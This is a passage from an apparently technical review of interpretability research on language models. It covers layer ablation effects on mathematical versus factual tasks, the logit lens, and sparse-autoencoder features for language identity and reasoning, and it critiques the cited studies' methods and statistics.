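The results for mathematics are different. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed the weights of one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested four versions of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The tasks were 1,000 school problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH500, which are harder, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

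The critical layers for mathematics were layer 23 in the Qwen models, at a relative depth of about 0.8, and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models, at about 0.5 to 0.6. Removing these layers cut accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10–30%. That range presumably leaves out the earliest layers, since Qwen could not write coherent text without layer 1, nor Llama without its first two.

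The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model, at all five difficulty levels and across topics. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining fixes which layers matter for mathematics and that later training does not change them. But the four versions of each model share a base model, so the evidence about where critical layers lie comes from only two pretraining runs. The critical layers were at clearly different depths in those two runs.

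Qwen stayed largely fluent without layer 23, which is the most direct evidence here that a layer can matter more for mathematics than for language. Nepal and colleagues give the example of a problem about how long a girl who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes will take to read 120. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly found a rate of 0.4 pages per minute and tried to divide 120 by it, but got 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also chose the right steps, but computed 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

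In both samples, the model still planned the solution but got the arithmetic wrong. The critical layers may therefore carry out calculations rather than reasoning in general, but two samples are too few to settle this. The study did not include logic puzzles without numbers, which could distinguish the two possibilities. It also did not measure fluency systematically or test languages other than English, so it does not show whether the model would still answer a Thai question in Thai.

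The contrast with TriviaQA may also come from the length of the answers. Suppose that skipping one layer gives each token a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, and skipping another gives it a 0.5% chance. A five-token trivia answer then avoids such errors 99.5% of the time with the first layer skipped and 97.5% with the second, so the two layers look similar. For a 200-token solution, the figures are 82% and 37%, so the second layer looks critical. A small difference between layers can thus become a large one on mathematics, even if neither layer is involved in reasoning.

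### How the scoring method changes the result

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, compared two ways of scoring models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, while removing one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In likelihood scoring, the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. In generation, the model writes out an answer. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

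This comparison is clean because the models and questions were the same. Results on other tasks give a rough idea of how large the differences are, but they mix the effect of the scoring method with that of the task.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest loss (percentage points) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 30 | Early layers |
| Key–value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 80 | First few layers |
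| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 6 | Early layers, with losses continuing into the middle |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Generation | 60 or more | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Over 50 | Layers 6, 23 and 35, among others |

The two mathematics tasks on Llama are the closest pair, and the largest loss in accuracy was about ten times greater on the task with generated answers than on MathQA. Part of this gap exists because guessing earns some points on MathQA, so accuracy has less room to fall.

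Song and colleagues conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how much models depend on their deeper layers. That seems right for models that must still generate text after layers are removed. But it doesn't show that the deeper layers do the reasoning, because generating an answer also requires the model to stay coherent, keep to a format and stop at the right point. Failures in any of these could explain the extra losses on MMLU when the model has to generate its answers.

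Two of the three Qwen3-8B layers are doubtful candidates for a "reasoning layer". Layer 35 is the model's last, so removing it changes the next-token scores almost directly. Layer 6 matters for ordinary text as well. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed it from Qwen3-8B and found that perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 73.9%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17. Showing that the third layer, layer 23, is specific to reasoning would also require measuring how its removal affects ordinary text.

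A limit on answer length can also distort the results. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, trained small add-ons to make models more robust to typos. One add-on seemed to raise accuracy on GSM8K by 7.3 percentage points, but that evaluation had counted unfinished solutions as empty. When the researchers allowed enough tokens for complete solutions, the same add-on lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. An ablation that makes a model write longer answers could similarly look harmful because the answers are cut off.

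### Visual reasoning and artificial aphasia

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) skipped each layer in models that take both images and text, and measured the error rate on text-only problems from GSM8K and MATH500. They divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds. Skipping layers in the late third increased the error rate most, while skipping early layers had comparatively little effect.

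They used a different intervention to find which layers process visual information. They took two images that differed in one attribute, swapped the activations at the image positions in one layer, and recorded how often the answer changed. Simple recognition depended mainly on early layers, while counting and reading text in images depended on early and middle layers. The apparent order, vision first and reasoning later, partly reflects the choice of methods. As in the copying network, late layers may still use image information that attention has already moved to other positions, which the swap does not change.

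Reasoning is not in the late layers of every model either. In the experiments of Nepal and colleagues, Qwen's layer 23 is in the last third of the model, but Llama's layers 15 and 18 are in the middle third.

Researchers have mostly used weight lesions to study language rather than reasoning. Two studies compare how pictures are named by damaged models and by people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports perturbing each layer of a 40-layer model with noise of varying strength. Averaged over noise strengths, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly after damage to the first layer and 71.9% after damage to the last, with a steady rise in between. Damage to layers 25 to 39 left most correct answers intact until the noise became strong.

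The damaged model reproduced some kinds of error better than others. Formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target, made up at most 8.4% of its responses at the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of about 38% in patients who mainly made this type of error.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) reports that lesions at layer 22, a depth of 0.55, produced the most patient-like responses, with a correlation of 0.514. The match got worse towards the first and last layers. Damage therefore resembles aphasia most at a different layer from the one where it does the most harm. Early damage may disrupt so much that the errors no longer resemble those of patients, who usually have a partial loss.

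Neither result shows that language and reasoning are separate in these models. In people, the case for separation depends on patients who do badly on language tests but well on reasoning tests. Picture naming tests only the language side of that comparison.

### Replacing a layer or changing its place

Even the question of which layers a model can spare depends on the test. Garcia compared two. Replacement copies layer $j$ into the place of layer $i$, so $j$ runs twice and $i$ not at all. Interchange swaps the two, so each still runs once. The distance between the layers is the average divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model $\mathcal{M}$ and those of the altered one. For interchange, this is

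$$d_{\text{interchange}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{M}_{i \leftrightarrow j}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

which is zero if the swap leaves every prediction unchanged. Garcia then removed the three layers that each test marked as most redundant and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Test used to choose the layers | Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
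|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Interchange | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replacement | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, removing the layers chosen by the replacement test would have done almost five times as much damage as removing those chosen by the other test. On Llama, the two tests chose entirely different layers, but removing either set did the same damage. A researcher who used only one test on Llama might have concluded that redundancy lies in the late layers or in the early-to-middle ones, depending on the test, with equally good support for either conclusion.

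The effects of removing several layers don't simply add up, either. Removing layers 1 and 2 from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 423%, but removing layers 1, 2 and 3 raised it by only 112%. Perhaps layer 3 does more harm when it receives the wrong input than when it is missing. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, which compared three model families and seven search algorithms, found that the layers chosen for removal depend on the objective used to choose them. It suggests that there may be no universal ranking of layers.

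### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Skipping each layer in turn on every task takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate a layer's importance from how much it changes the residual stream, commonly measured by the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure poorly predicts how much performance drops when the layer is removed. A layer can make a large change in directions that later layers don't use, or a small change that determines the answer.

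In Garcia's results for Llama-3.1-8B, a score based on such changes ranked layers 2, 3 and 5 as the least influential, but removing them raised perplexity by 489.5%, against 40.4% for three layers chosen at random. The same kind of score did better on Qwen3-8B when only one layer was removed. It selected layer 17, which did the least damage of the single-layer removals compared.

Labiosa and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they added typos and other errors to the input. At each layer, they measured how far the activations moved from those for the clean text. They also restored the clean activations one layer at a time, much as in causal tracing, and counted how many wrong answers this corrected. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring the clean activations generally helped least at the layers where the activations had moved most, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88.

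Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent data points. Gemma-2-9B had a positive correlation of 0.39, but the result failed the study's reliability check. The experiment also restored activations rather than removing layers, so it provides only indirect evidence about layer skipping.

Nepal and colleagues report evidence in the other direction. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their activations and compared the groups at each layer with those after the first layer. On mathematics, the groups changed most in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers. But they used a single prompt made of 14 problems and call the analysis exploratory. Together, these results give little reason to use the amount of change as a substitute for removing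 the layer.

### Separate mechanisms in one layer

A model that loses both its grammar and its arithmetic when a researcher skips layer 2 does not necessarily use the same mechanism for both. One set of neurons in the layer might join word pieces while another processes digits, and skipping the layer removes both. Experiments that removed only parts of a layer make this plausible. Nepal and colleagues found that, at layer 18 of Llama, removing the MLP did nearly all the damage to mathematics and removing attention did little. Song and colleagues could remove most attention heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B one at a time with little effect, but removing certain heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 percentage points.

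Redundancy can cause the reverse error. If two layers each contain a mechanism that serves both language and reasoning, skipping either layer alone may do little harm, so researchers can miss the shared mechanism.

A difference between tasks is also hard to interpret. Suppose a layer tracks which number belongs to which noun. A trivia question may need this once or not at all, while a mathematics problem needs it at every step, so skipping the layer would hurt mathematics far more even though both tasks use the same mechanism. The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if removing a second layer hurt factual recall but not mathematics. Nepal and colleagues found no such layer. Even such a pair of layers would only show that the two tasks depend on different layers. To learn whether language and reasoning share a mechanism within one layer, researchers have to remove its neurons or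 directions selectively and test both abilities after each removal.

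## Where language features appear across depth, and what removing them does

Researchers have also looked for features specific to language or to reasoning, rather than skipping whole layers. In some studies, they only read the contents of the middle layers and remove nothing.

### Reading the middle layers as words

A model normally converts the residual stream into token scores only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, makes this conversion early. The researcher takes the vector after any layer $\ell$, normalizes it and multiplies it by the model's output matrix $W_U$:

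$$\text{logits}_{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell}).$$

The scores show which words the model would rank highest if the remaining layers did nothing. Suppose a 32-layer model is translating the French "livre" into Spanish. The lens might show unrelated word fragments after layer 8, "book" after layer 18 and "libro" after layer 30.

Wendler and colleagues reported a progression like this in 2024 for Llama 2, a model trained mainly on English. According to *LangFIR*'s summary, early layers represent general lexical and semantic features, middle layers represent concepts in a space aligned with English, and later layers shift towards words of the target language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the same result as a sign that Llama 2 might use English as an internal language.

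The lens can't show which of these descriptions is correct, because it only outputs words, and every word belongs to some language. Suppose the first number of a vector represents the idea of a book and the second represents Spanish. The output matrix has the vector (1, 0) for "book" and (0.7, 1) for "libro". If a middle layer has the vector (1, 0.2), "book" scores 1 and "libro" scores 0.9, so the lens shows English. Nothing in the middle layer's vector is specific to English, but "book" is the closest match to the concept that both languages share.

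Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can test this more directly. A researcher might copy the vector from a run about a book into a run that translates "lemon" into Chinese. If the model then writes the Chinese word for "book", the patch changed the concept but not the output language. According to *LangFIR*, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used patching to show that language and concept can be separated, and took this as evidence for language-independent concepts in the middle layers.

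A 2024 study cited by Deng and colleagues narrowed the claim about English. In models with additional training on Japanese, the middle layers used both Japanese and English. The language the lens shows in those layers therefore seems to depend on the training data.

Deng and colleagues also argue that the logit lens often has large errors except in the last few layers, because activations are distributed differently at each layer and the output matrix is meant for the last one. The tuned lens reduces these errors by fitting a correction for each layer. But even an accurate reading would show only what information a layer contains, and as with probes, later layers may not use that information.

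### Removing two features per layer

Deng and colleagues therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with a separate one for each layer. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B, using translations of the same sentences into ten languages. For every SAE feature $s$ and language $L$, they computed

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{J \neq L} \mu_s^J,$$

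where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation on text in language $L$. A feature with an average of 20 on Chinese and 1 on each of the other nine languages would score 19 for Chinese. In most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest.

They then deleted the directions of the two top-scoring features, one layer at a time, and measured next-token loss on text in the target language and in the others. Loss rose much more for the target language, and the size of the rise varied greatly between layers. The other languages serve as a control, since an edit that caused general damage to the model would have raised the loss on all of them.

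Ablating the top two French features in Gemma 2 2B removes a feature shared with Spanish, a related language, at some layers but not at others. The second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features at layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15. Ablating the French pair at those layers raised the loss on Spanish as well as French, while the loss on Japanese hardly changed at any layer.

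In some layers, deleting both French features together raised the loss on French by more than the two separate deletions combined. Deng and colleagues call this a synergy between the features. The features may be redundant, so that either one is enough without the other. But the loss can also rise this way when the features' contributions to the logits just add. Suppose a French word competes with one English word and leads by 4 logits, and each feature contributes 2 of them. Deleting either feature raises the loss by 0.11, while deleting both raises it by 0.67, about three times the sum of the separate increases. Measuring the logits as well as the loss would distinguish the two explanations.

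What a language feature represents may also change with depth. Deng and colleagues placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish feature became more active on these nouns than when the nouns stood alone, and the French or Korean feature became less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. So a Spanish feature in a late layer depends partly on the surrounding sentence, while one in an early layer may mostly reflect the word itself. The test used only five sentences per language, and part of the trend may occur because activations are larger in later layers.

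*LangFIR* selects features without using text in other languages. It uses 100 sentences in the target language and 100 sequences of random tokens. It finds the features that are active on all the sentences, then removes those that are also active on all the random sequences, because they probably respond to things like punctuation. This usually left fewer than five features per language.

In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the top two features at each layer again raised the loss selectively for the target language. The effect was generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese than for Portuguese, German or Polish. For English, the loss hardly changed at most layers. *LangFIR* suggests that English is entangled with general concepts and is therefore spread over many features.

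The English result is weak evidence about what the model depends on. The top English feature had near-zero activation on English text, so the method had probably not found a direction that represents much of the information specific to English. Deng and colleagues left English out of their later experiments because it often behaves differently from other languages. A fairer test would remove a direction that demonstrably separates English from the other languages, such as the difference between the mean activations on English and on the other languages.

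### Is language concentrated in late layers?

*LangFIR* interprets the larger effects in later layers as evidence that language-specific information is concentrated there. But next-token loss favours this conclusion, because it depends on the exact word, and edits near the output change word scores directly. The late effects may therefore show where the model chooses French words, and provide little evidence about where it recognizes or understands French.

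*LangFIR* found that language features in late layers had much higher activations than those in early layers, so the same ablation probably also removes more from the residual stream at layer 30 than at layer 10, though not necessarily a larger share of it. Measuring loss on other languages does not control for this difference, because a French direction may have a large component only on French text.

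Differences between the SAEs add to the uncertainty. Each SAE leaves part of its layer's activations unexplained. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025), an SAE trained on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model explained 68.5% of the variance. SAEs can also split French over more features at one layer than at another, so the sweep could show a late peak even if the model depended on French equally at both layers. Refitting a probe for French after each deletion would show how much information about French was left.

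The pattern across layers is different for steering with features found in the same way. *LangFIR* told models to translate an English sentence into "a target language", without naming it, and added one language's features to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, outputs were most often in the intended language when the edit was in the early-to-middle layers. Translation quality, measured by overlap with a reference translation, was better with edits in the middle-to-late layers. The product of the two scores peaked in the middle layers, and both scores declined in the very late layers.

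The best layer for setting the output language is thus earlier than the layers where deletion raises the loss most. Both results fit an explanation in which middle layers carry a signal for the output language and later layers use it to select words. An edit in the middle would let later layers adapt to the new language, while a very late edit could change word scores but not the earlier computation that produced them. This remains a hypothesis, because adding a feature shows only that it can change the language, not that the model needs it. Testing whether the model needs the feature in the middle layers would require removing it completely there and counting how often the answers switch language.

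### Features for grammatical violations

*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* sets stricter conditions for a language feature, though it concerns grammar rather than language identity. It uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word. The pairs cover 13 phenomena, including subject–verb agreement and the choice of quantifiers. In six models, at depths of about 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85, the study selects the SAE features that are more active on the ungrammatical sentences and sets them to zero.

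A set of features counts as a detector of violations only if it meets three criteria:

1. **Effect on violations.** Deleting the features makes the ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than a random deletion.
2. **Stability.** The average log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and no differently from a random deletion.
3. **Preference.** The deletion favours the ungrammatical sentences over the grammatical ones, again more than a random deletion.

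The random control deletes the same number of features, chosen at random from those whose activations also differ between the two kinds of sentence. This is a better comparison than deleting random directions, but not an exact match, because the selected features have the largest differences and deleting them may change the activations more.

The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, that passed each criterion and its statistical test. Each of the first three columns includes phenomena that passed at one or more of the four layers. The last column includes only those that passed all three criteria at the same layer.

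| Model | Effect on violations | Stability | Preference | All three at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Apparent violation detectors turn up in 59 of 78 cases under the first criterion alone, but in only one case when all three criteria must hold at the same layer. Most of the features seem to affect how probable sentences are in general. Without the same-layer requirement, a phenomenon could pass one criterion at layer 3 and another at layer 10, with different features at each. The one remaining case is doubtful, because the study's detailed results for GPT-2 show the layer that meets the most criteria for each phenomenon, and none of those layers meets all three.

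The preference criterion is hard to interpret because its formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the deletion, when it should compare how much each one changed. For agreement between determiners and nouns in GPT-2, the deletion raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by 0.05. This is the expected pattern, but the criterion was not met because the model still preferred the grammatical sentences on average. For another phenomenon, the average favoured the ungrammatical sentences by about 3 units even under the random deletion, so the requirement of a positive value was already met. Comparing the results with the random deletion only partly corrects this flaw.

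The study places the best layers in the middle of the network, in line with earlier research. But for 8 of the 13 phenomena in GPT-2, the best layer was layer 10 of 12, the deepest one it tested. Since the criteria use sentence probabilities, closeness to the output may again have influenced this result. The negative result also doesn't rule out that the models represent violations in some other form. The study suggests that the relevant features may be spread over several layers, or that the SAEs may have merged them into other features.

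### The dispute over reasoning features

Most SAE research on reasoning has steered models instead of removing features. Galichin and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write long solutions like those of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They chose ten words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", that R1 uses much more often than reference solutions do. They searched layer 19 (depth about 0.6) for features active around these words and ranked them with a measure called ReasonScore. They judged 46 of the top 200 features to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

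Amplifying one of these features raised accuracy on MATH500 from 93.2% to 95.4%, and amplifying another raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. Galichin and colleagues took this as causal evidence that the features are responsible for reasoning.

The gains are less convincing than they look. The larger gain amounts to four of the AIME's 30 problems. The researchers also used MATH500 to choose the nine best of the 46 features, plus one that shortened the solutions, and then reported results on the same benchmark. The feature with the largest AIME gain made solutions slightly shorter, so longer reasoning does not explain that improvement.

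They also found none of the 46 features in the original Llama model, and concluded that training for reasoning had created them. They counted a feature as present if its cosine similarity with some feature of another SAE was at least 0.7. But by this rule, only 51% to 60% of the features reappeared in SAEs adapted to the same reasoning model and data. Since the rule misses 40% or more of features where they should exist, failing to find the 46 features in the original model is not reliable evidence that they are absent there.

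Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features that appear to detect reasoning respond to reasoning itself or just to words typical of it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then took a few of the tokens that activated a feature most, such as three single tokens or one three-token phrase, and inserted them into ordinary text.

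Inserting the tokens made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active. This range includes small effects and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, which makes a positive result more likely. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects. The share of features sensitive to tokens also varied by layer. With mathematical reasoning texts, it was 79% at layer 17 of Gemma 3 12B, 45% at layer 22 and 75% at layer 27. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, it was about 90% at the same three layer numbers.

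Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the remaining features to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, it guessed which pattern activated the feature, wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to avoid the pattern. Ma and colleagues then measured whether the feature activated on the text without reasoning and stayed inactive on the paraphrases. None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

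Ma and colleagues included the SAE from Galichin and colleagues in their experiments, and 77% of its candidate features reacted to inserted tokens with one dataset and 59% with the other. Ma and colleagues did not select candidates by ReasonScore, so they may not have tested the same 46 features. But ReasonScore selects features by their activity around ten words, which seems more likely to favour word detectors than the method Ma and colleagues used. A real feature for reconsidering a step could well respond to "wait", though, and a determined search might find counterexamples to many useful features. The results make the label "reasoning feature" doubtful, but they do not show that these features play no part in reasoning.

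Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might miss reasoning even when it is present. SAE training penalizes the total size of the feature activations. In a simple case with perpendicular directions, this penalty reduces every activation by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose a typical word contributes 1 along one direction and the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others, so both parts have length 1. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the word's activation falls to 0.8 and the reasoning activations all become zero.

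Whether a text is French is a stable property that one direction can represent, while reasoning steps vary from problem to problem. An SAE may therefore find clear language features but no clear reasoning features at a layer that contributes equally to both.

Steering experiments were inconclusive. Ma and colleagues amplified three features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and describe the results as minimal changes or losses. Amplifying one feature left AIME accuracy unchanged, but amplifying another lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. This is well below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so the edit may have prevented the model from giving usable answers.

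### Transferring features between languages

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added and removed features in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. (A different group ran the layer-removal experiments on MMLU.) They hypothesized that a model may be able to solve a problem but fail to activate the necessary computation when the problem is in a language with little training data. For each such language, they took problems that the model solved in English but not in that language, and kept the features that appeared in the correct English solutions and never in the failed ones. They then discarded the most frequent half of these features as too general, along with the rarest tenth.

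All edits were at layer 20, which is about halfway through Gemma 2 9B but 71% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on 311 mathematics problems. Without any edit, the model solved 56.9% of them in English.

| Test | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in this language, no edit | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Same problems, selected features added | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
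| Same problems, random features added | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| English problems, selected features removed | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| English problems, random features removed | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

Adding the selected features helped in all three languages, but the gain in Thai was only three problems, and random features helped slightly more in Vietnamese. The researchers used the benchmark's own correct and incorrect answers to select the features, which may have inflated the gains. The removal results are more consistent. Removing the selected features lowered the English score by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for random ones.

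This suggests that the model uses the selected features when it solves problems in English, but they may not be features for reasoning. The model wrote its solutions to English problems in English and to Thai problems in Thai, so a feature that appears only in the English solutions could represent English wording. Removing it could then hurt the solutions by impairing the model's English. To check, one could remove the features selected with English while the model solves the same problems in Spanish. If accuracy fell by as much as in English, the features would be more likely to serve reasoning in both languages.

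## Removing language-specific subspaces while a model reasons

Deleting features that occur only in English solutions may hurt a model's reasoning or only its English. A more direct experiment removes whatever distinguishes one language from another and counts how many problems the model still solves. Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, expecting accuracy to rise because they suspected that language-specific signals interfere with a computation that all languages share. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues later tested similar edits on one of the same models (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) and found that the most accurate version often answered in the wrong language.

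### Splitting the averages

Zhao and colleagues started from 7,500 problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and machine translations of them into ten other languages. They ran each model on every version and saved the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for each language, which gave eleven averages. With these averages as the columns of a matrix $M$, they looked for the split

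$$M \approx M_a \mathbf{1}^\top + M_s \Gamma^\top, \qquad M_a \perp M_s.$$

The vector $M_a$ is the part shared by all eleven languages. The columns of $M_s$ are the axes along which the averages differ, and $\Gamma$ holds each language's position on those axes. Eleven points can differ along at most ten independent directions, so $M_s$ has at most ten columns. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, gives the solution.

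Suppose the average vector is (4, 0) for English and (4, 2) for Thai. The shared part is then (4, 0), and the second coordinate is the only language axis.

The edit shrinks or enlarges a vector's component along the language axes:

$$\hat h = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^\top h.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a Thai question with the vector (3.8, 2.5) becomes (3.8, 0). At $\lambda = 0.4$ it becomes (3.8, 1.5), and at $\lambda = -0.4$ it becomes (3.8, 3.5).

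In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used removal strengths between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers, which weaken the language signal, and between −0.4 and 0 in the upper layers, which strengthen it again so that the model still answers in the language of the question. Each edit in the middle layers removes only part of the signal, but the edits accumulate. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, one schedule within these ranges applies 0.3 at layers 10–19 and −0.3 at layers 20–27. If the language axis were the same at every layer and no layer added to the signal, the signal would fall to about 3% of its original size by layer 19 ($0.7^{10}$) and return to only 23% by layer 27.

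Zhao and colleagues call the second step re-injection, but it multiplies whatever is in the residual stream at that point, including what the upper layers have just added. It doesn't restore the signal that the middle layers lost.

The edit applies only while the model processes the prompt, but the model still attends to the edited positions as it writes its answer. A switch to English in the answer must therefore come from how the model processed the prompt.

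To check what they had removed, Zhao and colleagues plotted the vectors of Qwen-2.5-7B before and after the edit. The vectors for other languages moved towards those for English, which hardly moved. This happened even for Chinese, although the model had a large amount of Chinese training data, and they did not determine why.

The geometry partly explains this. Complete removal moves every language's average to the shared part $M_a$, so if the English average hardly moves, it must already be close to $M_a$, as in the example above. The model may represent English as something like a default and other languages as departures from it.

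### Gains on ten models

Zhao and colleagues tested the ten open models, which had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Some were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and others were trained for long reasoning. The tests were MGSM (250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages), XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in five languages), and M-MMLU (translated exam questions in eight languages).

Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models, by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The table shows five of them.

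| Model | Accuracy before and after | Response-language fidelity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.82% → 70.76% | 79.75% → 84.44% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.15% → 85.42% | 27.24% → 27.27% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.69% → 48.19% | 84.44% → 84.44% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 69.64% → 71.16% | 55.96% → 56.04% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31% → 84.62% | 56.44% → 60.47% |

Fidelity did not fall in any of these models, which seems to rule out that the edit only made them answer in English more often. But two separate averages don't show whether the same answers were both correct and in the right language. If $A$ is accuracy and $F$ is fidelity, both in percent, joint accuracy $J$ can lie anywhere in the range

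$$\max(0,\, A + F - 100) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(A, F).$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B on MGSM, joint accuracy was between 49.6% and 69.8% before the edit and between 55.2% and 70.8% afterward. Because these ranges overlap, joint accuracy may have risen or fallen.

On XWinograd, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 68.13% to 74.00% and its fidelity from 98.70% to 99.90%. By the same formula, joint accuracy was at most 68.1% before the ablation and at least 73.9% after it, a gain of at least 5.8 points. A change in the language of the answers can't explain that gain, although other explanations remain.

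Even without the edit, Qwen-3-8B, like Qwen-3-4B, usually answered in a language other than the question's, so it is a poor test of whether the edit preserves the language of the question. After the edit, at least 58% of its answers were correct but not in that language. Its accuracy rose by 1.3 points with almost no change in fidelity, so a further shift towards English is an unlikely cause here too.

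### Could the gains be chance?

With 250 problems and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error of a single score is about 3 points. The standard error of a gain is smaller because both scores come from the same problems. For example, if the edit turns 17 wrong answers right and 13 right answers wrong in one language, the gain is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2.

Averaging over eleven languages would reduce this error to about 0.7 points if the languages were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same 250 problems are used in each. By this estimate, the 3.5-point gain for R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is much larger than noise would explain, but the 0.5-point gain for Qwen-3-4B could be noise.

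The choice of $\lambda$ creates a larger problem. Zhao and colleagues searched a grid of strengths for the best results, and they describe no separate set of problems for making this choice. Punglia and colleagues inspected the code that they released. For each language separately, it selects the pair of strengths that maximizes

$$2(A - A_0) + (F - F_0),$$

where $A_0$ and $F_0$ are the scores without the edit. Punglia and colleagues caution that the release does not identify which version of the code produced the published numbers.

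Such a search can produce a gain from noise alone. Suppose no setting has any real effect, and each shifts a language's score at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten independent settings would beat the unedited model by about 3 points on average. Neighbouring strengths give similar answers, so there are fewer independent tries, but the best of three would still show a gain of about 1.7 points, the same as the average gain measured over the ten models. Averaging over languages doesn't remove this bias, because each language's score comes from its own best setting. The real bias is probably somewhat smaller than in this example, since the rule for choosing settings also rewards fidelity.

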